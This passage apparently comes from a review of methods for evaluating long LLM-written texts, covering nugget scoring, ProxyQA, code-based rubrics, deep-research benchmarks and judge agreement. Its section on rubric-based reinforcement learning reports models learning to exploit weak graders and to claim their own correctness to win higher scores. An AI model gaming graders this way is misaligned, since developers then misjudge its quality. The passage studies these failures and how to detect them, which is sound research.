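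Splitting the reference is safer when the goal is to rank systems. A 2025 competition run by the US standards institute NIST used this method on answers of up to 400 words. Evaluators extracted key facts, called nuggets, from relevant documents and measured how many each answer covered, and a separate step checked each sentence against its cited source (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) found that automatic nugget scores ranked whole systems much as manual scores did, but agreement on single topics was weaker, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.36 to 0.54.

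The cost comparison may also reverse for long reports. On ASQA, reference splitting used more tokens than answer splitting, but a 9,000-token report might make 200 claims while its reference lists 40 required facts. At the prices used earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, and with 25 output tokens per claim or fact, splitting the report into claims in one call costs about $0.14, and checking it for all 40 facts in one call costs about $0.06. Judging the report whole costs $0.05. Checking each fact in a separate call would cost about $1.62, or $0.15 if the calls share a stored copy of the report. Separate calls may not be worth even $0.15. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three LLM judges on mostly short texts and reached the same main conclusions whether the judges checked all criteria in one call or each criterion in its own call.

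All of this depends on having a reference that describes a good answer. Harwick council's records can show that the claim about Eastmere is false, but they were not written as a list of what the report should cover. Splitting them would penalise the reply for each irrelevant entry it left out, and would reveal the missing answer about winter only if the records mentioned it.

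## Proxy tests: questions answered from the text and criteria run as code

A proxy test, like the set questions about the Harwick reply, replaces "How good is this report?" with a question with a checkable answer. The result is evidence of quality only if texts that pass the test tend to be good.

### ProxyQA: what a reader can learn from the text

Tan and Guo (2024), in *PROXYQA*, built such a test for reports. It has four steps:

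1. Five researchers wrote 100 broad questions on subjects from computer science to history.
2. For each question, they wrote short true-or-false statements that a good report should settle. They passed the lists around, adding and checking statements, until all agreed that the lists covered the topic. The average list has 15.5 statements.
3. The model under test sees only the broad question and writes a report.
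4. A second model, the reader, gets the report and one statement at a time. Using only the report, it answers "True", "False" or "Not mentioned".

The score is the share of answers that match the key, averaged over two readers, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo. Rewritten as statements, the earlier questions about the Harwick reply might look like this, with one about the town's hills in place of the one about its depot:

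| Statement | Key | Reader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| An electric bus costs £150,000 more than a diesel one. | True | True |
| The savings repay the extra cost within 12 years. | True | True |
| Eastmere has replaced its entire fleet. | False | True |
| Cold weather shortens an electric bus's range. | True | Not mentioned |
| Electric buses can climb Harwick's steepest street. | True | Not mentioned |

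Two of the five answers match, so the reply again scores 0.40.

New Bing, a Microsoft chatbot that searched the web, scored highest at 39.4%, followed by GPT-4-Turbo at 33.9%. Length alone did not raise scores, since LLaMA2-13B wrote the longest reports, at about 1,900 words, and scored 4.1%. These percentages depend on who wrote the statements. Every model's score fell as more experts added to the lists, and New Bing's 39.4% is the share it covered of what five experts considered essential.

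Five postgraduates rated reports by GPT-4-Turbo and New Bing so that ProxyQA could be compared with human preferences. ProxyQA and two versions of a GPT judge evaluated each report five times.

| Evaluator | Agreement among its own five verdicts | Agreement with individual people |
|---|---|---|
| ProxyQA | 88% | 66% |
| GPT judge, one report at a time | 49% | 45% |
| GPT judge, reports side by side | 51% | 44% |

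The human judges agreed with one another only 52% of the time. If they never judged a pair to be tied, even a method that always gave the majority verdict would match just 68% to 72% of their individual verdicts, so ProxyQA's 66% is close to the limit. However, the sample included only 20 reports.

The comparison also gave ProxyQA two advantages. The postgraduates rated only how well a report covered the necessary information, which is what ProxyQA measures, so the result doesn't show that ProxyQA predicts overall quality. ProxyQA also had the experts' answer key, while the GPT judges relied on their own knowledge. The GPT judges preferred GPT-4-Turbo's reports, but people preferred New Bing's. Tan and Guo attribute this difference to GPT judges favouring GPT models, though a judge without web access may also have failed to recognise the newer facts in New Bing's reports.

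The reader can answer from its own knowledge instead of the text, which affects the score. Any capable model knows that cold weather shortens an electric bus's range, so it might answer "True" even if the reply never mentions winter, raising the score from 0.40 to 0.60. It is less likely to know about Harwick's steepest street. When experts checked 100 of GPT-4's answers, they accepted 91. The other nine include misreadings of the report and answers from outside knowledge, but the paper doesn't give separate counts. The effect was probably small, because a reader that often used its own knowledge would have scored LLaMA2-13B's uninformative reports above 4%. An evaluator can test for this problem by giving the reader a blank document, and can then drop every statement it still labels true or false.

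Another weakness is that the test scores a wrong claim the same as no claim. A report whose position on every statement was chosen by coin flip would score about 50%, more than New Bing did. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones would remove the incentive to guess, and would lower the Harwick reply's score to (2 − 1)/5 = 0.20. The test would still miss invented facts that no statement covers, poor organisation and poor style.

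Asking about one statement per call costs more than the earlier estimate for set questions. At the same Claude Opus 5.5 prices, 20 statements about a 9,000-token report would cost about $0.73, or $0.09 if the calls share a stored copy of the report.

### Instructions planted in a long text

A test can also specify what the text must include and where, then check those places. *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) asks models for a year's diary or menus, a skyscraper described floor by floor, or a city described block by block. Each prompt contains three types of instruction: for a single place (an art gallery on floor 11), for a range (company offices on floors 32 to 39) and for a repeating interval (a garden on every tenth floor). A program finds the relevant passages, and an LLM answers whether each contains the required item. This question is so narrow that the LLM's answers matched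 all 300 labels the researchers assigned by hand.

The researchers illustrate the scoring with a three-storey building. Floor 1 needs a coffee shop and a reception desk, and every floor needs a washroom, which makes five requirements. The model describes a coffee shop and washroom on floor 1 and a washroom on floor 2, then stops. It has written 2/3 of the floors, met 3/4 of the requirements for the floors it wrote, and met 3/5 of all the requirements.

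Reporting the three figures separately shows why a model fails, as in these results for texts with a target length of 16,000 tokens:

| Model | Sections written | Requirements met in those sections | All requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 35% | 33% |
| Qwen2-72B | 94% | 30% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 43% | 24% |

GPT-4o followed instructions better than GPT-4o-mini in the sections it wrote, but it often stopped after a few examples. Models generally followed fewer instructions after about 4,000 tokens. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current models.

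This test covers only the planted items, so a text can pass it and still be dull or absurd. About 45% of the long outputs were very repetitive, and diaries set in San Francisco recorded warm weather into December.

*LongGenBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is a different test with the same name, in which a model answers at least 30 unrelated questions in one long response. On school maths problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 75.6% and Llama-3-8B's from 79.6% to 32.5%, but Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell only from 86.2% to 85.0%. Reading a long prompt did not cause the drop. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 74.3% when it saw all the questions but had to answer only one, compared with 55.3% when it answered them all. Accuracy also fell towards the end of the response, but the questions ran from shortest to longest, so the later ones may have been harder. The test measures whether a model stays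 accurate while writing at length, but it can't measure the quality of an argument or structure, because a list of maths solutions has neither.

### Criteria turned into code

The tests above still need an LLM to read the text. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) removes the LLM from scoring. An LLM reads each criterion once and writes a Python function that awards points to a text. These functions can then score any number of texts without an LLM, and the same text always gets the same score. In the experiments, a text's total score is the sum of the functions' scores.

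Three LLMs wrote the functions, each in three versions: plain Python, Python with two common language-processing libraries, and Python with a wider set of tools, such as a detector for medical warning signs. The researchers tested all nine programs on pairs of answers from three collections: HealthBench, ArgQuality (arguments) and HelpSteer (general requests). The table gives the share of pairs in which the better answer got the higher score, with ties counted as errors.

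| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no rubric | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B, yes or no for each criterion | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Best of the nine programs | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Average of the nine programs | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The best program differs between collections, and the researchers identified it only after seeing the results. A program chosen in advance would probably score closer to the average, which is well below GPT-5.5 on all three collections. The lead of 0.91 over 0.90 on ArgQuality is a difference of one pair out of 94.

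Beating Qwen3-30B is also less impressive than it looks, because yes-or-no verdicts on a few general criteria produce many ties. On ArgQuality, the smaller Qwen3-14B scored 0.65 with yes-or-no verdicts and 0.90 when it rated each criterion from 1 to 10.

On HealthBench, the programs did about as well as guessing. They used five general criteria, such as accuracy, rather than the physicians' criteria for each question. As described earlier, the pairs are also unreliable because nobody checked that the "good" answer was better. This may explain why GPT-5.5 itself reached only 0.64.

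The fastest set of programs averaged 0.0088 seconds per comparison, a reported 192 times as fast as Qwen3-30B, which took 1.688 seconds on a high-end graphics processor. At those speeds, a million comparisons would take 2.4 hours with the programs and 19.5 days with Qwen3-30B. The program that scored 0.91 on ArgQuality belongs to a slower set, which was only 13 times as fast as Qwen3-30B.

The published code shows what the programs measure. GPT-5.5's function for cogency, or how well an argument's reasons support its conclusion, gives up to 10 points. A text earns them by having at least 40 words, sharing words with the question, and containing terms such as "because", "therefore", "however" and "study". This invented argument for electric buses in Harwick would get all 10:

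> Harwick should buy electric buses because the moon is made of diesel. A study of spoons offers further evidence. However, the council once owned a piano, and several pianos are taller than a bus. Therefore every bus in Harwick is, on average, a Tuesday.

The original reply to the council would score 9, losing a point because it has no word such as "evidence". It gets one of its points by accident, because the program checks for a reason by searching for the letters "as", which appear in "Eastmere".

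Claude Sonnet 4.6's function for medical accuracy has a similar problem. It counts an answer as contradicting itself when both phrases in a pair appear, such as "recommended" and "not recommended", or "should" and "should not". But any text that contains "not recommended" also contains "recommended", so an answer that uses both negative phrases to warn a patient would lose 4 of 20 points.

Code can still do well on ArgQuality because good arguments tend to be longer and use more linking words than bad ones. The functions measure these correlates rather than cogency itself.

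Han and Kim got a very different result when they gave an LLM the option of not using code. In their study of disputed criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 could assign each of 75 sub-criteria to one of four simple checks (repeated phrases, a cut-off ending, formatting errors, or word overlap with the source), but it assigned none. This is compatible with the results of Dhole and colleagues, whose LLMs had to write a function for every criterion and could use any code they liked. Together, the studies suggest that a program can approximate many criteria, but that a simple text check is rarely equivalent to a criterion. Code is safest for mechanical requirements, such as a word limit, a required heading or a sum that has to add up.

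### High scores without quality

A text can do well on a proxy test without anyone trying to cheat. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), essays by LLMs had higher average marks than Korean students' essays at every school level. The LLM essays got full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings, which added 4.7 points to their lead. The total score didn't show that they got lower marks than the students' essays for natural phrasing, creative expression and varied vocabulary.

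Training on the score makes the problem worse. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader passes certain bad answers, the model can learn to produce more of them, which researchers call reward hacking.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a small Qwen model on medical and science questions. One LLM graded the model's answers against a rubric during training, and three stronger LLMs checked the grades. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three checkers rejected.

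With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The starting levels probably reflect ordinary grading mistakes, so the rise is better evidence of reward hacking than the levels themselves. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450, although the scores it received from the weak grader kept rising.

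The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size, illustrated here with the Harwick report:

- Partial answers (36%): a criterion asks for purchase and running costs, and the grader passes a report that gives only the purchase cost.
- Unstated content (35%): a criterion asks for a warning about winter range, and the grader infers one from a remark that the council should "consider the climate".
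- Loose matches (29%): a criterion asks how many buses the depot can charge, and the grader passes a general paragraph about charging.

Training with a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, did not solve the whole problem. Strong judges still preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric and the original model's answers when they didn't. Training had mostly improved completeness, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness had declined. None of the criteria deducted points, so adding more material was unlikely to lower the score. The judges without a rubric were also LLMs, so the study doesn't establish which answers people would prefer.

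A trained model can also raise its score by praising its own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a judge gave high scores to responses that claimed to be correct. The researchers then told the judge to ignore such claims and to quote the text that met each content criterion. They removed the credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one. The mean score fell from 0.83.

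Requiring quotations makes it harder for a text to get credit for content it lacks, but doesn't fix a badly chosen criterion. *Rubricon* (2026) warns against criteria such as "Does not fabricate data", because a response with no substance passes. It recommends requiring the positive equivalent, such as calculating a result from the figures in the prompt. Removing every prohibition would go too far, since a rubric without deductions can reward padding, as apparently happened with Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric.

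Developers can watch for reward hacking by grading the same answers with a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, using a stronger judge from a different model family. If one judge is consistently more generous, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. But if both judges use the same rubric, neither will penalise faults the rubric omits, so someone has to read a sample of the answers without the rubric to find them.

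## Research reports written by AI agents

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web in several rounds and writes a report with citations. Its reports combine most of the difficulties described so far. Benchmarks for these agents differ in how they split a report, and a recent study compared their results with those of a judge that reads two whole reports and picks one.

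### How three benchmarks split a report

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, collected 100 research tasks in 22 fields from experienced practitioners. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, does all the splitting. It starts from four fixed qualities (comprehensiveness, insight, following the instructions and readability) and proposes weights for them several times per task, which a program averages. It then writes weighted criteria for each quality. Finally, it reads the report next to a reference report, written by Google's own research agent in April 2025, and scores both on every criterion:

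S = Σ W × w × s  
final score = S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference))

Here s is the score on one criterion, w is the criterion's weight within its quality, and W is the weight of that quality. Suppose the four qualities have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the Harwick question. The reply scores 4, 5, 5 and 8 out of 10, so its S is 4.9. The reference scores 8, 8, 9 and 8, so its S is 8.2. The reply's final score is 4.9 / (4.9 + 8.2) = 0.37. A report as good as the reference would score 0.50, and one with full marks only 0.55, so good reports get similar scores.

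The method uses a reference because judges gave nearly every report a high mark when they scored it alone. Du and colleagues also found the reference to be the most useful part of the method when they compared the method's verdicts with experts' preferences on 50 Chinese tasks, each with reports by four agents.

| Version | Agreement with experts on pairs |
|---|---|
| Full method | 71.3% |
| Without any weights | 71.1% |
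| With the same criteria for every task | 68.3% |
| Without the reference report | 66.6% |
| Plain request for a score | 58.9% |

If these rates cover all six pairs per task and all three experts, they come from 900 judgments, and the weights improved only two of those judgments. The plain request was already good enough to rank the agents. Its average scores for the four agents correlated at 0.99 with the experts' averages, although a high correlation is easy to reach with four systems of different quality.

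DeepResearch Bench checks citations separately. A model extracts each statement that has a link, removes duplicates, and decides whether the linked page supports the statement. This takes less work than the claim-checking programs described earlier because it doesn't search for evidence, but it ignores statements without a link and accepts a false statement if the linked page contains the same error. Citation accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the report. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the highest accuracy, 94%, with about 10 supported citations per report, but its reports scored 28.5 out of 100 for quality. Google's agent had an accuracy of 81%, 111 supported citations per report, and the highest quality score, 48.9.

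*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses criteria written by people rather than a model. One person drafted a task and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made final changes. The paper calls these people experts, meaning that they had a strong science or engineering background and worked on subjects they knew, not that they were specialists in each subject. The benchmark has 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria, each weighted from −5 to 5. Criteria weighted ±4 or ±5 are mandatory. Many criteria cover things the user didn't ask for but a well-informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. The best agents of late 2025 met less than 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed these unstated requirements or reasoned poorly about what they had found.

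DeepResearch Bench II takes its criteria from investigative articles by experts. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), it has 132 tasks and 9,430 criteria on information, analysis and presentation. A program extracted the criteria, and people then revised them and spent more than 400 hours on expert review, or about 2.5 minutes per criterion. *ResearchRubrics* took more than 2,800 hours, or about 65 minutes per criterion, though some of that time went into the tasks themselves. But when criteria come from an expert's article, an agent can lose points for taking a sound approach that the expert didn't take, a problem that also affected the legal criteria described earlier.

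### CompareDR: a hybrid method against a direct comparison

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected reports from nine agents on each of 40 tasks from these three benchmarks. It argues that two reports can both meet the requirements and still differ in how much they help the reader. On Japan's elderly consumer market, for example, one report might model total spending up to 2050 under several assumptions, while another describes which groups of older people will want which services. It is hard to tell from a list of requirements which report is more useful.

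Their hybrid method therefore uses 776 criteria for single reports and 323 guidelines for comparing two. It works in four steps:

1. The judge, GPT-5.5, reads one report at a time and scores it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, such as whether a spending estimate states its assumptions.
2. For each pair, a model maps the claims and reasoning in both reports, links them to passages, and lists the differences relevant to each guideline. The judge then says which report is better on that guideline and by how much, once in each order. For readability, it reads the full reports instead.
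3. If a verdict depends on a particular claim, the judge can ask another model to check the cited page or run a short search.
4. A statistical model turns the comparisons into scores and averages them with the single-report scores.

To test the method, a member of the project team read 80 pairs of reports and chose the better one or called a tie. The reader did not see the agents' names or any automatic scores. Wu and colleagues compared those choices with four kinds of automatic verdict. In the direct comparison, GPT-5.5 read both reports and gave a verdict. OpenRS is an earlier method that writes new criteria for every pair. The last row uses each source benchmark's own scoring method for its tasks.

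| Method | Pairs matched, of 80 | Agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid method | 69 | 86.25% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Direct comparison | 67 | 83.75% | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| OpenRS | 63 | 78.75% | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Source benchmarks' methods | 51 | 63.75% | 0.37 | 0.59 |

The hybrid method chose correctly on two more pairs than the direct comparison. The uncertainty range for the difference runs from 3.75 percentage points in favour of the direct comparison to 8.75 in favour of the hybrid, so the test doesn't show that the extra work improved accuracy.

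The source benchmarks' methods did much worse, even though hundreds of hours of expert work went into them. They score reports one at a time, and judges are much better at comparing reports than at scoring them separately, as the earlier *DeepResearch RewardBench* results showed. Some of the gap may also come from the judge models, because the source methods didn't all use GPT-5.5.

The hybrid method missed all seven of the reviewer's ties. It agreed with the reviewer on 69 of the other 73 pairs (95%), so ties account for most of its errors. If two systems are about equally good, the method will still tend to name a winner.

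Only one person judged each pair, so these figures can't be compared with how often two people agree. A second reader might have agreed with the first on 95% of the pairs or on 70%. Some of the 80 pairs also differ widely in automatic score, and those are probably easy for any method to judge.

### Recognising a better or worse version of the same report

A developer often needs to know whether a change improved a report. Wu and colleagues tested whether evaluation methods can tell. They took one report per task and had an AI system, Codex Astra, write one better, one worse and one equally good revision. Three people reviewed the editing plans, and a further human review confirmed that the revisions came out as intended. The edits changed the analysis, the wording of claims, the synthesis or the presentation, but kept the facts and the topics covered. Each method then scored the original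 and the revision, and a program counted small score differences as ties. One revision lacked a score from one method, which left 119 revisions.

| Method | Better versions recognised, of 40 | Worse versions, of 40 | Equal versions, of 39 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid method | 32 | 19 | 26 | 64.2% |
| Same coverage, each report scored singly | 6 | 14 | 29 | 37.8% |
| DeepResearch Bench's method | 12 | 20 | 17 | 40.8% |
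| Source benchmarks' methods | 21 | 16 | 6 | 34.1% |

The second row is the fairest comparison because it uses the same judge as the hybrid method (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, not GPT-5.5) and covers the same points. However, it turns every comparison guideline into a score from 1 to 5. It missed 34 of the 40 improvements, probably because judges that see one report at a time often give similar reports the same score.

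These results are optimistic for all the methods because the researchers chose each method's tie threshold using the same 119 revisions. The revisions also put the source benchmarks at a disadvantage because many of their criteria depend on whether a report contains certain information, which the revisions did not change.

Most of the hybrid method's advantage in diagnosis came from readability. Wu and colleagues checked whether each method detected the change in the quality that the editor had targeted. The hybrid method was right in 70 of 123 cases and single scoring in 50. On readability, the hybrid method was right in 21 of 25 cases and single scoring in 6. On all other qualities combined, the hybrid method was right in only half of the 98 cases, or 49, compared with 44 for single scoring. On evidence, it was right in 8 of 18 cases and single scoring in 9.

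The test is good evidence that comparing reports works better than scoring them one at a time. But it didn't include a direct comparison of the original and the revision, so it doesn't show whether the hybrid method recognises changes better than a single call in which the judge sees both versions.

### What each part adds and what it costs

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the hybrid method and repeated the test on the 80 human-judged pairs.

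| Version | Pairs matched, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full hybrid method | 69 |
| No feedback from checking claims | 69 |
| Summaries instead of maps of the reasoning | 67 |
| Comparisons only | 66 |
| Single-report scores only | 62 |

Checking claims made no difference to the total, so an evaluator who only wants the winner could leave it out. A check can still reveal that a source doesn't support an important claim in the better report. The comparisons-only version matched one pair fewer than the direct comparison, even though it used findings from the earlier audits. With 80 pairs, differences of one to three pairs could easily be due to chance.

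Evaluating the 360 reports used at least 688 million tokens, including retries, or about 1.9 million per report. The total leaves out 1,422 requests whose usage the researchers couldn't recover. At the prices used earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, 688 million tokens in the same proportions of input and output would cost about $3,800. Directly comparing every pair of reports on the same task, in both orders, would cost about $250 if the reports averaged 9,000 tokens. Nine agents make 36 pairs per task, or 1,440 in all.

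Comparing a new agent with a few existing ones is usually enough to rank it. In a simulation of adding an agent to six others, comparing it with two of the six on each task instead of all six used an estimated 64% fewer tokens and changed its total score by an average of only 0.3 points out of 100. Its rank stayed the same 93% of the time. Most of the errors involved two agents with nearly equal scores, so a developer choosing between close competitors needs more comparisons.

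Choosing a consistent judge also matters. On the same 20 tasks, swapping the order of the reports reversed 6% of GPT-5.5's verdicts on single guidelines, 13% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's and 15% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. DeepSeek still ranked the four agents in that test in the same order as GPT-5.5, but Gemini's ranking had a correlation of only 0.40 with GPT-5.5's.

### The right choice with the wrong explanation

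The reviewer in *CompareDR* also said which report was better on each of five qualities. The hybrid method matched these judgments less often than it matched the overall choice (86%): 79% for reasoning, 73% for synthesis, 68% for readability, 65% for meeting the request and 59% for evidence.

This can happen because errors on single qualities can cancel out in the overall choice but remain in the explanation. Suppose one report is better on all five qualities, and a judge gets each of them right 70% of the time, independently. If the judge chose the report that won on at least three qualities, it would pick the better report 84% of the time, but it would get all five qualities right only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). These figures are only a guide, because real qualities are not independent and do not all favour the same report.

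A quick comparison of two reports can fail in the same way, by picking the better report for the wrong reason. Suppose a second report for Harwick council covers winter range, gives the right charging capacity and has clear headings. If the judge prefers this report because of its headings, a developer who trusts that explanation will add headings to the next version but still leave out winter range.

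*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026) measures how much agreement depends on the level of analysis. It examines ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions that averages four scores for each report: the share of required points it covers, the share of its paragraphs that are relevant, the share of citations that support their claims, and the share of claims that their citations fully support. Experts ranked reports from six systems in sets of three, spending 45 to 50 minutes on each set.

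The benchmark's ranking of the systems, averaged over many questions, had a Kendall's tau of 0.40 with the experts' ranking. On single questions, tau was only 0.25. The overall score matched 51.6% of the experts' pairwise preferences, and the experts matched each other on 55.0%. These percentages are low partly because the experts could call a tie, and a tie against a preference counted as a disagreement. When such cases counted as half an agreement, agreement between experts rose to 82.9%.

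A ranking of six systems can also depend heavily on one of them. Excluding the research tool Elicit raised tau for the systems from 0.40 to 0.70. The researchers had put all the reports in the same format, which may have made Elicit's less appealing to the experts.

In a smaller test, experts chose 20 questions close to their own field, ranked the reports, and rated each report separately on the four qualities. The table shows how often the automatic scores agreed with each kind of judgment.

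| Automatic score | Agreement with experts' overall preference | Agreement with experts' rating of the same quality |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of required points | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| Citations that support their claims | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Claims with full support | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% |

The coverage score is reasonably good at measuring coverage, although it looks worse than guessing when judged by overall preference. Researchers who want to know whether a criterion works therefore have to ask people about that criterion, which raised the time per set to 90 minutes in this study. The citation scores matched expert judgments better once the experts and the judge assessed the same claims, with agreement of 75% on whether citations support their claims and 69% on whether claims have full support.

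Hwang and colleagues also had experts write questions on topics they knew intimately. Agreement on the overall preference was lower on these questions, at 57.3%, and the researchers conclude that LLM judges resemble general researchers more than specialists. The evidence for this is weak, because the two tests used different questions and, with only 60 and 75 comparisons, the gap of 8 percentage points could be chance.

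Their results do help explain the high agreement in *CompareDR*. Agreement rose substantially when they limited their analysis to three systems of clearly different quality. In *CompareDR*, the seven agents whose reports humans judged in pairs had total scores from 39 to 84 out of 100, so the better report was probably obvious in many of the pairs.

### What judges look at when they choose wrongly

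The explanations in *DeepResearch RewardBench* show that judges comparing reports directly, without the rubric, mostly erred by relying on qualities it didn't contain. One question was how well reinforcement learning works for small language models compared with distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The rubric gave the most weight to explaining why distillation works better. One report covered 10 of the 18 available points and the other covered 6. All three judges chose the weaker report because it had newer sources and more concrete test results.

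Whether this is a mistake depends on the reader. Someone deciding what to build might well prefer recent test results to an explanation. The three annotators who checked the labels agreed with one another only 63% of the time before discussing their differences, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may be reasonable preferences.

Other judgments are plainly wrong. Two reports on Chinese films correctly gave the takings of *Nezha 2* as 154.46 *yi* yuan, or about $2.1 billion (a *yi* is 100 million). Two judges read *yi* as "billion" and called the figure fabricated in one report but didn't object to it in the other. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Flash praised a report for its precise numbers and named studies, even though the report had no references and Gemini acknowledged that the studies might not exist.

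Liu and colleagues found that these errors cluster by model. More than 80% of the knowledge errors came from Qwen3-235B, and about 80% of the cases in which a judge mistook length or layout for depth came from DeepSeek-V3. Adding a judge from another company could correct some of these errors. It wouldn't stop judges from relying on the wrong qualities, which every model did at about the same rate, so the evaluator has to tell the judge which qualities matter.

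### High agreement on selected cases

In several other benchmarks for research reports, LLM judges reportedly agree with experts at least as well as experts agree with each other. The table lists their figures alongside those already described.

| Study | What people and judges assessed | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Pairs of reports | 71.3% | 68.4% |
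| Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ICBCBench* | Pairs of financial reports | 72.9% | 71.1% |
| Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II* | Yes-or-no criteria for financial reports | 84.8% | 81.1% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Pairs of computer science reports | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | Pairs of reports | 86.3% | Not measured |

Except for *CompareDR*, the highest agreement in the table is on yes-or-no criteria, probably because each requires less judgment than a whole report. Judges also do well on even narrower questions. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used links between Wikipedia articles to generate 44,102 criteria for 144 tasks (about 306 per task). To meet a criterion, a report only has to cover the relationship between two linked subjects, and the judge's verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.893 against human labels.

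That figure means the judge can tell whether a relationship is in the report, not that a good report would include it. The agent sees only a broad question and may leave out a relationship because it doesn't matter to the reader. The benchmark is more useful for showing how an agent covers a subject. Its breadth score measures how many directions a report explores, and its depth score how far it follows each. Claude Opus 5 led on both, with 53% for breadth and 62% for depth.

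*FinResearchBench II* reaches high agreement partly by discarding criteria on which its judges disagree. LLMs wrote 14,450 criteria based on ten commercial products' reports on 104 questions from users of a financial research service. Three judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) then applied every criterion to all ten reports on its question. The benchmark kept only the 3,687 criteria on which the judges agreed for every report. It then removed those that every report passed or every report failed, which left 2,600, or 18% of the original set.

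This filter may reject many sound criteria by chance. In a sample that three financial analysts also judged, the LLMs were unanimous on 85% of single verdicts. If every criterion had the same 85% chance of a unanimous verdict on each report, only 20% would get unanimous verdicts on all ten reports (0.85¹⁰). The actual figure was 26%. Criteria that call for interpretation are probably more likely to fail, since verdicts in the insight category were the least consistent when one model judged the same items again.

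Luan and colleagues also report that the LLMs and the analysts gave the same answer 98.7% of the time, but this covers only the 71% of sampled verdicts on which each group was unanimous. They acknowledge that a criterion that survives the filter is reproducible and informative but not necessarily correct. It may not be important either. And because the criteria come from the ten reports, a point that all ten missed will rarely become a criterion. If none of the ten reports on Harwick's buses had mentioned winter, the benchmark probably wouldn't include a criterion about it.

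*ICBCBench* has experts write the rubric for each report, but its test of the judges leaves out contested cases. More than 30 financial experts scored reports by five agents. Li and colleagues then dropped the samples on which the experts' scores were inconsistent, which left 36 samples on 15 questions. On these, the judges' scores differed from an expert's by an average of 12.2 points out of 100, while two experts' scores differed by 15.4. The judges may do well on clear cases, but the test doesn't measure how they do on contested ones, where an evaluator would most want help.

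The benchmark also gives a reason to check facts separately. The agents also answered financial questions with a single correct answer. OpenAI's o3-based research agent had the highest score for English reports, 71.8, but answered only 37.5% of the English questions correctly. Grok 3's agent scored 56.4 for its reports and answered 10% of the questions correctly. These results show that an agent can write a highly rated report without being reliable on facts, though they don't prove that the reports contained errors, because the questions were not about the reports. The scoring formula barely reflects this risk. The expert rubric counts for 80% of a report's score, citation accuracy for 10% and the quality of the sources for 10%. A report with 80 points on all three would drop only to 72 if none of its citations supported the text.

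## Stories and other creative writing

Unlike a research report, a story may have no question to answer or facts to check, and readers can dislike a story that contains no mistakes. If a story's quality comes from how its plot, characters and language work together, scoring each separately may miss it.

### Fourteen tests for a short story

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) tried to split creativity into parts. They began with the Torrance tests, which measure fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration in creative thinking. Eight creative writing experts proposed 126 ways to measure these qualities in fiction, and the researchers condensed them into 14 yes-or-no tests. The tests include whether the ending feels earned rather than abrupt, and whether the story's turns are both surprising and appropriate. A story's score is the number of tests it passes.

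Ten other experts applied the tests to 48 stories of about 1,400 words, with three experts per story. Twelve stories came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote another 12 from one-sentence summaries of the *New Yorker* plots. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with 30.0% for Claude's stories, 27.9% for GPT-4's and 8.7% for GPT-3.5's.

The experts agreed only moderately on single tests (an average kappa of 0.41), but their totals had a correlation of 0.69, so Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend using the tests as a set. However, the professional stories passed about 12 tests on average and the AI stories about three, and that gap is wide enough to produce a high correlation by itself. If the experts' totals within each group were uncorrelated and had a standard deviation of 2.5 tests, the correlation across all 48 stories would still be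 about 0.7. The experts could clearly tell *New Yorker* stories from the AI stories of 2023, but they might not agree on which of two good stories is better.

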